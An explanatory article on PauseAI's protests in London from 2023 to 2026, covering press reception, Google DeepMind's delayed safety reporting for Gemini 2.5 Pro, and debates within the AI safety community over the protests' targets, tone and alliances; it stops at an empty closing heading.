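# Reception and criticism of PauseAI's protests in London

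## What has PauseAI done in London, and how has the press reported it?

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants the world to stop building more powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in 2023, according to *Pressing pause on AI*, a preview of one of the protests by the local news site SW Londoner. Private donors fund it, and it is active in more than 14 countries. The British chapter, PauseAI UK, runs the London protests. Its director, Joseph Miller, is a former software engineer now studying for a doctorate at Oxford in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it carries out a task.

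PauseAI is worried about existential risk, the possibility that AI more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. It wants a treaty to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, while leaving existing products alone. *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the UK chapter's review of its own record, describes a plan in which an international agency would decide when companies could safely develop more powerful systems. Governments would enforce the halt through the supply of advanced chips, which only a few firms control. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year pursuing this. It considers Britain a good place to campaign because Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, and because OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have their second-largest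 offices in the country.

### From a pavement protest to a mock trial, 2023–2025

A campaigner named Alistair Stewart organised the first London protest in May 2023, outside Google DeepMind's office in Handyside Street, King's Cross. He planned protests there on Friday 19 May and Monday 22 May, and on the weekend between them outside a conference of the effective altruism movement, from which many people who work on AI risk come. Protesters would call for a global moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. PauseAI (2023) promised a tone that was "informative, inclusive and even humorous", with placards, leaflets for DeepMind's staff and possibly costumes, and said that everyone would stay on the public pavement. The organisers hoped for up to 30 people. In an interview with Westminster Extra three years later, Miller remembered only two, himself and Stewart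 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

By October 2023 the campaign had turned to governments. On 21 October PauseAI and its allies held protests in seven places across six countries, including Parliament Square in London. The organisers' notice, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, claimed the record for all seven combined. The protests came shortly before the British government's first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where PauseAI planned its next protest for 1 November, according to Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group. The London crowd must have been small, since PauseAI UK's review puts the chapter's largest protest before spring 2025 at fewer than 50 people. According to Valentine Jones in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*, about 20 members returned to Parliament Square in February 2025, and Miller complained that governments were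 pressing on "with no consent from society".

The protest of 30 June 2025 had a sharper design. PauseAI staged a mock trial of Google on the doorstep of the DeepMind office. The charge was that Google had broken promises on safety testing, made at a summit in Seoul the year before, when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. PauseAI wanted three things from the company:

- a definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use;
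- a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models;
- the names of the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their work.

A moratorium remained the "ultimate goal", but the group presented the day's request as a modest one, that Google keep its word.

Will Douglas Heaven recalled the following year, in *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) for MIT Technology Review, that a few dozen people came. That figure is a poor measure of support in London, because PauseAI had just held its first international conference there, with around 60 volunteers from the UK and abroad, and PauseAI UK openly says it uses conferences to fill protests. One protester interviewed by the local paper had flown in from Philadelphia. In August, a group of 60 British lawmakers took up the accusation, as Nolan (2025) reported for Fortune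 in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

### The King's Cross march of February 2026

PauseAI UK held its next large protest with Pull the Plug, a British group founded in late 2025 by Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug campaigns mainly on harms that AI already causes, and it wants citizens' assemblies (panels of ordinary people) with legal power to decide how AI develops. On Saturday 28 February 2026, the two groups marched from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross, stopping for speeches outside Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. The day ended in a church hall in Bloomsbury, where participants discussed their fears about AI in small groups.

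The official demand, set out on PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, was only that the head of every AI company "publicly state their support for a pause in principle". Each would promise to stop if all the others stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries were complying. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said something close to this, so the organisers directed the demand mainly at his rivals.

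Accounts of the march's size vary widely. Heaven, who walked with the protesters for MIT Technology Review, saw "a couple hundred", and the activist outlet Real Media gave a similar number in *Pull the Plug*. PauseAI (2026) claimed "more than 300" in its press release that day, though its British chapter later said "around 300". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, estimated 300 at the peak in *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* and also reported Pull the Plug's own total of 500 for the whole day, including the assembly. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a media volunteer for Extinction Rebellion recalled marching "with thousands of other people".

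Most of these numbers are compatible. Two observers who judge a moving column by eye may differ by a hundred, and a count of everyone who passed through in an afternoon will exceed a count at the fullest moment. Even so, 500 seems high. Real Media described "dozens" of people at the assembly, many of whom had presumably marched, so Pull the Plug's total would be right only if many others joined for part of the route and then went home. "Thousands" can't be right, because both organising groups had every reason to report a big crowd and neither went above 500. A peak of 200 to 300 fits the evidence best, at the upper end of the 130 to 300 that SW Londoner had told its readers to expect.

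### Downing Street, and a march of perhaps a thousand

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, then personally estimated the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. These events gave PauseAI an audience it had not had before. PauseAI UK called a protest at the gates of Downing Street and asked the government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI.

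Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 16 September. Foot's date is safer because he quotes Miller speaking at the protest and his paper printed photographs of the crowd, whereas IBTimes UK used a stock picture. Foot gives no attendance figure, but he writes that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the campaign in the preceding days, without giving a source.

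PauseAI followed this with the March Against AI Extinction on 21 November 2026. The usual attendance figure is about 1,000, which would make it more than three times the size of the February march, but that figure comes from a single sentence in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a two-minute item on the website Auton AI News about a different demonstration. Mills does not give the route or say who counted, and attributes the description of the rally as PauseAI's largest yet to PauseAI itself. Because estimates for the February march varied, this single and possibly second-hand figure is best read as "several hundred or more".

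The demonstration Mills was writing about took place two weeks later, on 5 December, when Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street. PauseAI was not an organiser, but the event is easy to confuse with PauseAI's own because it was called March Against the Machines, a name that Real Media and Extinction Rebellion had both used for the joint march in February. Pull the Plug's advance notice for the December march, *Let People Control AI*, focused on misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres.

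### What reporters led with

Local newspapers have covered the London protests longest, and their reports tend to open with the threat of death from AI. *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser's report on the mock trial for the Islington Tribune, began with the warning that everybody could be "wiped out". It then quoted Louis Bergman, the visitor from Philadelphia, who told readers that AI would kill them and their children, before turning to Google's broken promises. PauseAI had built its own case on accountability, and conceded on its page for the event that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction". But the protesters talked about extinction when a reporter asked them, and a reporter with that quotation was unlikely to start with the definition of "deployment".

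Loubser put the accusation to Google DeepMind. A spokesperson replied that the company was committed to developing AI "safely and securely" and would keep adapting its testing and reporting as the technology changed. The reply didn't address the specific complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the article includes no follow-up on it and no check of the protesters' claims. Ella Hughes, who organised the event, cited German studies in which law graduates struggled to find work because of AI, but the article doesn't name any of them.

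Coverage of the February march was more varied, partly because the marchers had a wider range of complaints. Heaven opened with the chant "Stop the slop!", slop being slang for low-grade AI-generated content, then described a woman with a homemade billboard on her head and a placard calling Hassabis "Demis the Menace". He found the mood "pleasant, even fun", with little sense that anyone's life was at stake. One man who worked in finance had come with his roommate because he had little else to do that Saturday. Heaven also reported the organisers' reasoning at some length. Miller told him that AI could cause a catastrophe without a rogue superintelligence if someone were foolish enough to put it in charge of nuclear weapons. Matilda da Rui, a co-organiser, said she could not see why anyone who understood the problem would work on anything else.

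Heaven also distinguished good complaints from bad ones more readily than most. He called one marcher's theory that inaudible sound from data centres makes people living nearby paranoid "conspiracy-adjacent", but called the same marcher's worry about finding reliable academic sources "reasonable". He reported that most people he met doubted that companies would take notice of them. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI worldwide, agreed, and said he hoped instead to protect whistleblowers and discourage talented people from working in the industry. OpenAI declined to comment.

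Transformer focused on the coalition. Its report began with Fournes telling the crowd that "we do not agree on everything". The reporter then looked for those disagreements and found illustrators who said AI was stealing their work, people worried about water, and a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. The reporter also questioned the movement's prospects, calling the turnout "tiny" beside other recent London protests and noting that earlier campaigns for citizens' assemblies had rarely got far. One marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, though extinction was still his main worry.

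Real Media and Extinction Rebellion described what sounds like a different event. Real Media began with the Pentagon's plans for military AI, then covered corporate power and the electricity demands of data centres, with two academics, Rachael Kent and Tom Stoneham, as its main speakers. It gave Fournes a short paragraph and did not mention human extinction, the reason PauseAI exists. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote about nature, jobs and creative work. When a passer-by asked for her biggest fear about AI, she chose to talk about data centres because warfare and surveillance were harder to explain to a stranger during a march.

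One marcher wrote in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that attending would feel more worthwhile if the press covered the march "as being about extinction", and that coverage of it as a protest against billionaire technology bosses would be disappointing. The same writer judged SW Londoner's coverage "surprisingly positive" and MIT Technology Review's "mixed". That seems fair. SW Londoner quoted both Miller and a Pull the Plug spokesperson, along with a remark by Hassabis that he would support a pause if there was "international collaboration". It quoted no critics of the march. PauseAI UK says The Independent and The Wall Street Journal also covered the march.

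By autumn, the press was covering the extinction warning itself. IBTimes UK put the 10 per cent figure in its headline, although its subheading added that experts "remain split on likelihood and timing", a qualification that the local reports lack. In September 2026, Foot wrote of a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", or within about four years, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Foot may have combined the estimate with Coxon's warning, which Miller described to him in similar words, but the error makes the danger look much closer than Hubinger's estimate did.

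Huck magazine took the most personal approach. Ginnia Cheng's *The people fighting back against an AI future* (October 2026) opens with Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has suspended her astrophysics degree because she believes AI could end humanity within two years, and who cries about it several times a week. Cheng treats her with sympathy and does not challenge the two-year figure. A few paragraphs later, after the line "Forget killer robots", the article turns to redundancies, unpaid artists and data centres. It uses Rehman's fear to introduce other people's grievances, much as several accounts of the February march used PauseAI's demand.

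Across this coverage, reporters tested the campaign better than they tested its central claim. Heaven and Transformer's reporter asked whether marching would work and whether the allies belonged together. But neither they nor Loubser, Foot or SW Londoner quoted a scientist who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. The articles show that some well-informed people are frightened, but give readers little help in deciding whether that fear is justified.

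### Is it all marketing?

Foot reported that some sceptics of the extinction warnings saw the September announcements as a possible "marketing ploy", or as brinkmanship between the United States and China. The suspicion of marketing arises because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful, and investors and customers may notice only the claim about power.

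Miller told Foot that it was "totally understandable" for people to suspect "some bizarre marketing stunt". He denied that it was one, arguing that many of the world's leading scientists agree about the risk, and said he wished it were a hoax.

This is a reasonable reply about motives, but he could have made it stronger. Coxon had just given up his job at Anthropic, so he was unlikely to be promoting the firm, and PauseAI has no AI product to sell. Its press release for the February march cited Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a standard AI textbook. He said most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. But the release also pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement about the severe risks of AI. People who suspect a sales pitch will give those signatures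 no weight, and PauseAI would lose little by leaving them out when talking to such people.

A second version of the complaint is harder to answer because it does not accuse anyone of lying. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, an account by someone who joined the February march, describes "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers", whose warnings of doom also praised the technology as transformative and suggested it could do much good with some moderation. On this view, a sincere warning can advertise AI just as effectively as a cynical one. Miller's appeal to the scientists does not answer this objection. If the scientists are right about what AI will be able to do, the speakers were describing it accurately and the free publicity is a side effect, but if they are wrong, PauseAI has been helping the companies it marches against.

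## Is Google DeepMind the right company to protest against?

Google DeepMind has been PauseAI's main target in London since 2023, but some people who share the group's fears think it is the wrong target. The company employs many researchers who work on making AI safe. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and its chief executive until August 2026, has said he would support a pause. Protesters who accuse the company of recklessness may put its engineers off safety work, because they will associate the subject with the people shouting outside. If the protests seriously damaged the company, less careful rivals would gain.

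Few people have made this argument about the London protests, and no DeepMind employee seems to have made it in public. Its parts come mostly from online debates about blockading OpenAI, an open letter to Hassabis, and a hunger strike that PauseAI did not organise.

The idea that DeepMind is comparatively careful is about half right. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that asks outside experts to grade AI companies on safety, ranked DeepMind third in both of its 2025 indexes. It scored in the C range, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but well ahead of Meta and xAI. The institute wants AI development to slow down, so it may grade harshly, but that would not obviously change the ranking. In August 2026, however, Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*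 describes fears that the team would lose access and independence.

So a protest that pushed people from DeepMind to Anthropic or OpenAI would not obviously make the world less safe, though one that helped xAI might. In 2025 PauseAI asked DeepMind to publish safety reports on time, and in 2026 it asked for a promise to stop if everyone else stopped. It has not asked DeepMind to fall behind its rivals. The company also has bigger problems than the protests. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its next flagship model was months late, and that it had lost the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI.

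It is harder to tell how the staff feel about the protests. They are willing to criticise their employer. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against a contract with the Pentagon, and that 98 per cent of the union members who voted at DeepMind backed an attempt to unionise. But this is weak evidence that they support the protests, because someone can oppose a military contract and still resent being told that their research may kill everyone.

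### The unilateralist's curse

The worry about hostile engineers came up in a 2023 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The user Alistair asked why people who feared AI weren't taking direct action against it, and listed tactics from pickets and slow marches to occupying offices and sabotaging computing equipment. Another user replied that such action could be a case of the "unilateralist's curse", and gave a blockade of OpenAI's offices as the example.

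The curse arises when many people can each take a risky step without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic person decides whether it is taken. Suppose that 20 people are considering a blockade that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

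The critic warned that OpenAI's engineers could become hostile to safety efforts, the issue could become polarised, and the public could picture killer robots from *The Terminator*. The critic suggested consulting a larger group before acting and listening to people who disagreed.

Alistair asked whether the same objection applied to protests against fossil fuel companies. The critic thought it applied less, because experts broadly agreed that more carbon dioxide is bad but did not agree that AI would cause extinction. The critic added that there had already been many climate protests, so one more was unlikely to set the tone for the cause, and that a clumsy climate policy usually cuts emissions somewhat, while a clumsy AI policy might achieve nothing. Alistair answered that people could support a moratorium without believing in extinction, and that the last point was an argument for competent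 policy rather than for no policy. The critic remained unsure but leaned against direct action.

This objection is much stronger against a blockade than against what PauseAI did in London. The first protest there was lawful, and its organisers advertised it in advance on the same forum, where anyone could object. After three years of protests, another one is much less likely to set the tone, so the critic's reasoning about climate marches now supports PauseAI. The curse is also a good argument for a pause. If several companies can each build a dangerous system, the one most optimistic about the risk will build it, whatever the others think.

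### Why the organisers chose DeepMind

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations of their promises, but had focused on Google because it was close by. DeepMind is the only leading AI developer with its headquarters in Britain, so British voters and politicians have a better chance of getting its attention than a Californian company's.

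The notice for the first protest, in May 2023, quoted a more ambitious argument from Max Tegmark, who was explaining the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Tegmark described technology executives as idealists who would like to slow down but cannot resist their shareholders. "Without the public pressure, none of them can do it alone," he said. On this view, an executive's sympathy is a reason to protest, because the protest gives him an excuse to slow down.

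But Tegmark was talking about pressure on the whole sector, so his argument does not justify singling out one company. An executive who faces protests when his rivals don't is in a worse position to slow down. The February 2026 march fits Tegmark's reasoning better than the 2025 mock trial, because the marchers stopped at several companies and asked all their chief executives for the same promise.

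The organisers' other argument does justify singling out Google: it had made specific promises, and they believed it had broken them.

### What Google promised, and what it published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google agreed to assess the risks of its most capable models, including before deploying them, and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It also agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders, such as governments' AI safety institutes, took part in the testing.

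The dispute is about how Google applied these promises to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main dates, from TIME and Nolan, are:

- **25 March 2025:** Google releases the model without a safety report. Within days it offers the model to all of its free users, who number hundreds of millions.
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that the release is "experimental", that Google has already run safety tests, and that it will publish them at the full launch.
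- **16 April:** Google publishes a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested, with only a brief section on safety.
- **28 April:** A 17-page version gives details of the tests. It mentions "third-party external testers" but does not name them.
- **Late June:** Google publishes a longer report, and PauseAI holds its mock trial on the 30th.
- **29 August:** PauseAI UK publishes an open letter to Hassabis, signed by 60 British politicians.

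At the mock trial, the protesters alleged that the report was late and lacked detail, and that Google had concealed who tested the model. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* adds that Google refused to tell a Fortune reporter whether governments had been involved. PauseAI also accused the company of breaking earlier promises, at least in spirit, including a 2023 pledge at the White House to publish reports on major new models. Fortune (2025) had already accused Google of abandoning that pledge in April.

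The politicians made much the same case in August, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and repeating the three demands of the mock trial. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who compared Google to a carmaker that invites the public to report back when the brakes fail.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The company did not say when these checks took place. Google then told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 to AISI only after releasing it. It also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

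Google's worst failure was its delay in naming its testers. It had promised to explain whether governments were involved, but did so only after five months, a protest and a letter from 60 politicians. The late report is a less clear-cut failure, because the Seoul text sets no deadline. But a product offered to hundreds of millions of people is hardly an experiment, and a promise to inform the public about a model does little good if the information arrives weeks after people start using it.

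The accusation about outside testing before release is the least certain. The phrase "as appropriate" gives Google a lot of discretion, and only the timing of AISI's access is public. One defender of the letter called it "a fairly safe bet" that no other outsider had tested the model before release either, which may be true but is a guess.

### Was Google worse than the others?

Other companies had also released models without prompt or detailed safety reports. TIME pointed out that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Nolan added that Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI had decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

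A critic on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected to the August letter's targeting of Google. The critic wrote that Google was at worst third-best at publishing its test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. The critic also thought the letter focused on the wrong moment, because most of the danger comes from what companies do with powerful models internally before release. A strict deadline on release day could also force safety staff to rush their tests, so the critic preferred a deadline of a month after release.

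A defender replied that Meta and xAI already had bad reputations, while most people thought well of DeepMind and did not know it had broken its word. The defender added that Google had made promises about public releases, so those were the ones campaigners could enforce, and that if nobody did, companies would learn that they could ignore safety commitments. After reading more of the evidence, the critic apologised for commenting too soon and agreed that Google "didn't fully comply", but added, "Maybe I just don't care much about these particular commitments."

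Google broke at least one of its promises, and PauseAI seems to have been entitled to protest about it. People can still disagree about how much the promise mattered. Someone who thinks the real danger lies in secret internal models will see the campaign as a lot of effort spent on paperwork.

### Did the letter change anything?

PauseAI UK's review of its record mentions that Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release, "a couple of months after the letter was published". The review does not claim credit for this, but it includes it in a list of achievements and introduces it with the word "notably".

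The order of events proves very little. Several facts would help to show whether the letter was the cause:

- when Google and AISI agreed on the access, since an agreement made before 29 August could not have been a response to the letter;
- whether AISI had tested earlier Gemini models before release, in which case Google may simply have returned to its normal practice;
- whether other companies, which had received no such letter, gave AISI more access in the same months;
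- what the people at Google and AISI who made the decision say about it.

PauseAI UK offers none of this. Early access for AISI also wasn't one of the letter's three demands, which were all about what Google publishes and when. If the letter had been driving Google's decisions, its publishing practices would be the first place to look for a change. The embarrassment of August quite plausibly made Google more careful with its next model, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

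The letter does deserve credit for a smaller disclosure. Google had ignored an earlier question about whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it answered when TIME asked about it for a story on the letter. The public then learned that the British government's testers had received the model late.

### The hunger strike of September 2025

A week after the letter, Michaël Trazzi, a documentary maker, began a hunger strike outside the DeepMind office. He acted on his own initiative, in support of Guido Reichstadter, who was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in the United States. A second striker, Denys, flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. PauseAI did not organise the strike, although its British chapter held a screening in Parliament the following month of Trazzi's film about a Californian AI bill. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025)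 reproduces Trazzi's statement, which asked Hassabis to declare that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so".

Mikhail Samin, who also worries about AI risk, criticised both strikes on LessWrong. He argued that a hunger strike works when the target must either give in or look like a villain, and when the strikers have a sound strategy and enough supporters. He thought these strikes had too few supporters to force a company to do anything. He called them "vibe-protesting", meaning that the strikers felt powerless and resorted to something dramatic. He also thought the demand was poorly chosen, because the other companies would never all agree to stop unless the American government made them. In his view, Trazzi should have asked Hassabis to call for governments to stop everyone.

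Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter. He denied treating Hassabis as a villain and said his own demand was reasonable given what Hassabis had said about safety. He also said that Business Insider had run two articles, that he had given three more interviews within a day, and that passers-by, including Google DeepMind employees, had been supportive. Samin answered that a hunger strike casts its target as a villain even if the striker doesn't intend it to. He said he would "(somewhat) change my mind" if the coverage went viral in the United States with a good message.

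Samin is right that a conditional promise would not stop anyone by itself. But another commenter, who was sceptical of hunger strikes, thought making the demand conditional was clever because DeepMind would give up almost nothing by agreeing, and its agreement would be a publicity win for the campaign for a pause. By the February 2026 march, Hassabis had gone some way towards meeting the demand by supporting a pause in principle, though that is vaguer than promising to join one. PauseAI used his words to press his rivals. As with the letter, nobody has shown that the strike caused his support.

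Trazzi's account is also some of the only evidence of how DeepMind's staff react to protesters outside. It suggests that not all staff become hostile, though employees who disliked the strike probably just walked past.

### Hassabis and his staff in late 2026

Hassabis has since moved closer to the protesters' position. In July 2026 he proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Semafor reported that companies would show it new models 30 days before launch, and that if it found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a "slowdown". Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explained that the body would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Eli Tyre asked online whether the plan would cover a powerful model that a company used internally and never released, a problem the critic of PauseAI's letter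 had raised a year earlier.

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Hassabis said that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). At a summit in Dublin in October, he called the year's hacking incidents involving AI "early warning shots" and said that bigger ones could come within a year or two, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). Most recently, on 1 December, he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called the regulation of AI "very important", according to *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网).

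These statements no longer set DeepMind apart. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also said they agreed with Amodei. If PauseAI left alone every company with a sympathetic leader, it would have few left to protest against.

Hassabis also has less power than he did. In August he became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the company day to day and reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, according to Nolan. Even before that, Hassabis's goodwill did not always decide the outcome. A researcher who resigned over the Pentagon contract has described sending him a proposal on the subject. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but it made no progress before Google signed the deal. Protesters in King's Cross who want a decision from Google now have more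 reason to address Pichai.

A contract dispute in November 2026 showed how little outsiders can know about opinion inside the company. Researchers at DeepMind in Britain objected to a clause that forbids them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives. They had checked their contracts after two colleagues resigned over military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google removed the restriction on former employees from new contracts but not from existing ones. It also said it does not apply the clause to people who have left, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in the London office. One anonymous employee told The Washington Post that the public had a right to know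 about the technology's potential harms, according to a summary in InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026).

Under a clause like this, an employee takes a legal risk by saying that PauseAI is right about Google, but not by defending the company. The lack of public support from DeepMind's staff is therefore poor evidence that they oppose the protests. The clause also gives outsiders a better reason to protest at DeepMind in particular, since they can say things that employees may be afraid to say.

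Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, would go further, and in October 2026 he published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A protest might make DeepMind a less comfortable place for safety researchers to work. This matters little if they should leave anyway, as Bengio advises, but much more if they are what keeps the company careful. In that case, Bengio's essay is also a concern, because it could persuade them to leave.

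## Do the tone and the alliances of the protests damage the cause?

Some of PauseAI's sharpest critics share its fears and belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, policy workers, funders and forum writers who work on severe risks from AI. Some of them think that people chanting outside offices make the subject look silly and hinder those trying to write laws. Others accept protest but object to PauseAI's allies, because onlookers who see it march with artists and opponents of data centres may not realise that anyone there fears extinction. The complaint about silliness comes mainly from online arguments about PauseAI in general, while the complaint about allies is mostly about PauseAI UK's march with Pull the Plug in London on the afternoon of 28 February 2026.

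### "Juvenile stunts"

*What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes complaints about tone. Much of the thread is about whether a pause would be good policy, but Marcus Abramovitch also objected to PauseAI's conduct. He wrote that its "juvenile stunts" made advocates of AI safety look less serious, and that its protesters called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. He would rather people drafted legislation, lobbied for safety standards or trained researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the subject of Joseph Miller's doctorate.

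When another user asked for evidence, Abramovitch linked to the first video he found by searching YouTube for "pause ai protest". He said the protesters in it chant that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Demis Hassabis and Amodei are "reckless". Someone pointed out that nobody in the video calls anyone evil. Abramovitch said he had "potentially misremembered" but thought he was still "directionally correct". A further reply called the chant about Hassabis "pretty tame" and suggested that Abramovitch simply didn't want PauseAI to succeed. He answered that he was unsure whether a pause was a good idea, and that he criticised his own side because it was more likely to listen.

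Nobody in the exchange said where the protest in the video took place, so it may not have been in London. The language would have fit a London protest, though. The February 2026 march had a "Demis the Menace" placard, and PauseAI UK's sign-up page described the race between AI companies as "breathtakingly reckless". Anyone who finds the word "reckless" juvenile will object to PauseAI's official position as well as its chants.

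Some of the other evidence against PauseAI turned out to concern Stop AI, a separate organisation. One critic in the thread complained about an "abysmal" press release that made PauseAI sound like cranks, and other users replied that Stop AI had issued it. In another discussion, someone accused PauseAI of interrupting a talk to call a chief executive a murderer, then checked and withdrew the accusation because Stop AI had done it. A PauseAI organiser replied that Stop AI's founders had been in PauseAI until the organiser threw them out for wanting to do "illegal things and disruptive stunts".

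These mistakes weaken the case against PauseAI's own conduct, but they also suggest that the public may blame PauseAI for stunts it forbids. If people who follow AI safety closely can't tell the two groups apart, passers-by are unlikely to do so.

### Amateurs on the pitch

An anonymous user in the same thread supported Abramovitch by comparing AI policy to a football match. In this comparison, professionals who know the rules and train together are scoring some goals when someone from a casual league tries to join in. The newcomer makes the team look bad to its opponents, and the professionals waste energy covering for the newcomer's mistakes. A supporter of PauseAI answered that this team had no strikers and that hardly anyone was trying to score. The anonymous user called this "completely false" but said they could not elaborate. The supporter replied that this secrecy was part of the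 problem.

Elsewhere in the thread, the same user said that the match was in Washington, where "experience and relationships" matter and PauseAI, in the user's view, had neither. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. The analogy might still hold in London, but PauseAI UK's record there gives it little support. The group published the politicians' letter to Hassabis only two months after the mock trial. By its own account, it also helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. It has since proposed amendments to a bill on cyber security.

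So protesting has not shut PauseAI UK out of Parliament. It may still have made work harder for quieter groups, but the critics in the thread gave no example of a minister or official whom a protest had put off. Such cases might well stay private, as the anonymous user implied, but the charge shouldn't carry much weight if nobody can check it.

Maxime Fournes and Matilda da Rui of PauseAI answered the wider objection in mid-2026 using the work of Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist. Moyer thought a movement needs four roles, filled by ordinary citizens who accept the cause, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force the issue from outside, and "change agents" who organise the public. Fournes and da Rui see PauseAI as a change agent, though they expected most readers to take it for a rebel because it holds protests. In their view, the protests show politicians how many voters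 care, while policy groups write the proposals. They recalled that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at their Brussels conference but asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because it is one politician's remark reported by the people it flatters, but better-drafted policy papers could not meet the need it describes.

Another critic in the 2024 thread thought any such movement was premature. Without a scientific consensus like the one on climate change, this critic wrote, activists who blockade an AI company and talk about extinction look like a "doomsayer caricature", as if Extinction Rebellion had protested in the mid-nineteenth century. A supporter replied that a better comparison was the late 1980s, when climate scientists had begun to warn politicians. The supporter's comparison has held up better than the criticism, because Amodei,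 Altman and Elon Musk spoke up for a slowdown in September 2026. They did not endorse PauseAI's treaty, but protesters who ask for a slowdown are now asking for something these industry leaders say they want.

### The official tone

PauseAI UK has a written policy on tone. In its first-year review, the group said it takes a "more measured tone than a typical advocacy group", uses positive imagery and politically neutral language, and has an "absolute commitment to non-violence". Many of its members had never campaigned before, which it considers a strength because people who dislike politics may find such a group easier to join. It promised that the February march would be "nonviolent, legal, and liaised with the police", and suitable for families.

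The policy addresses the fear of violence better than the fear of embarrassment, because organisers can refuse to block doors but can't control what every placard says. At the February march, one homemade sign used an obscenity about AI and another showed a pig with the ChatGPT logo in an unflattering place. PauseAI UK had also agreed to let its partners speak that day, and its policy did not bind them.

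### Which researchers have lent support?

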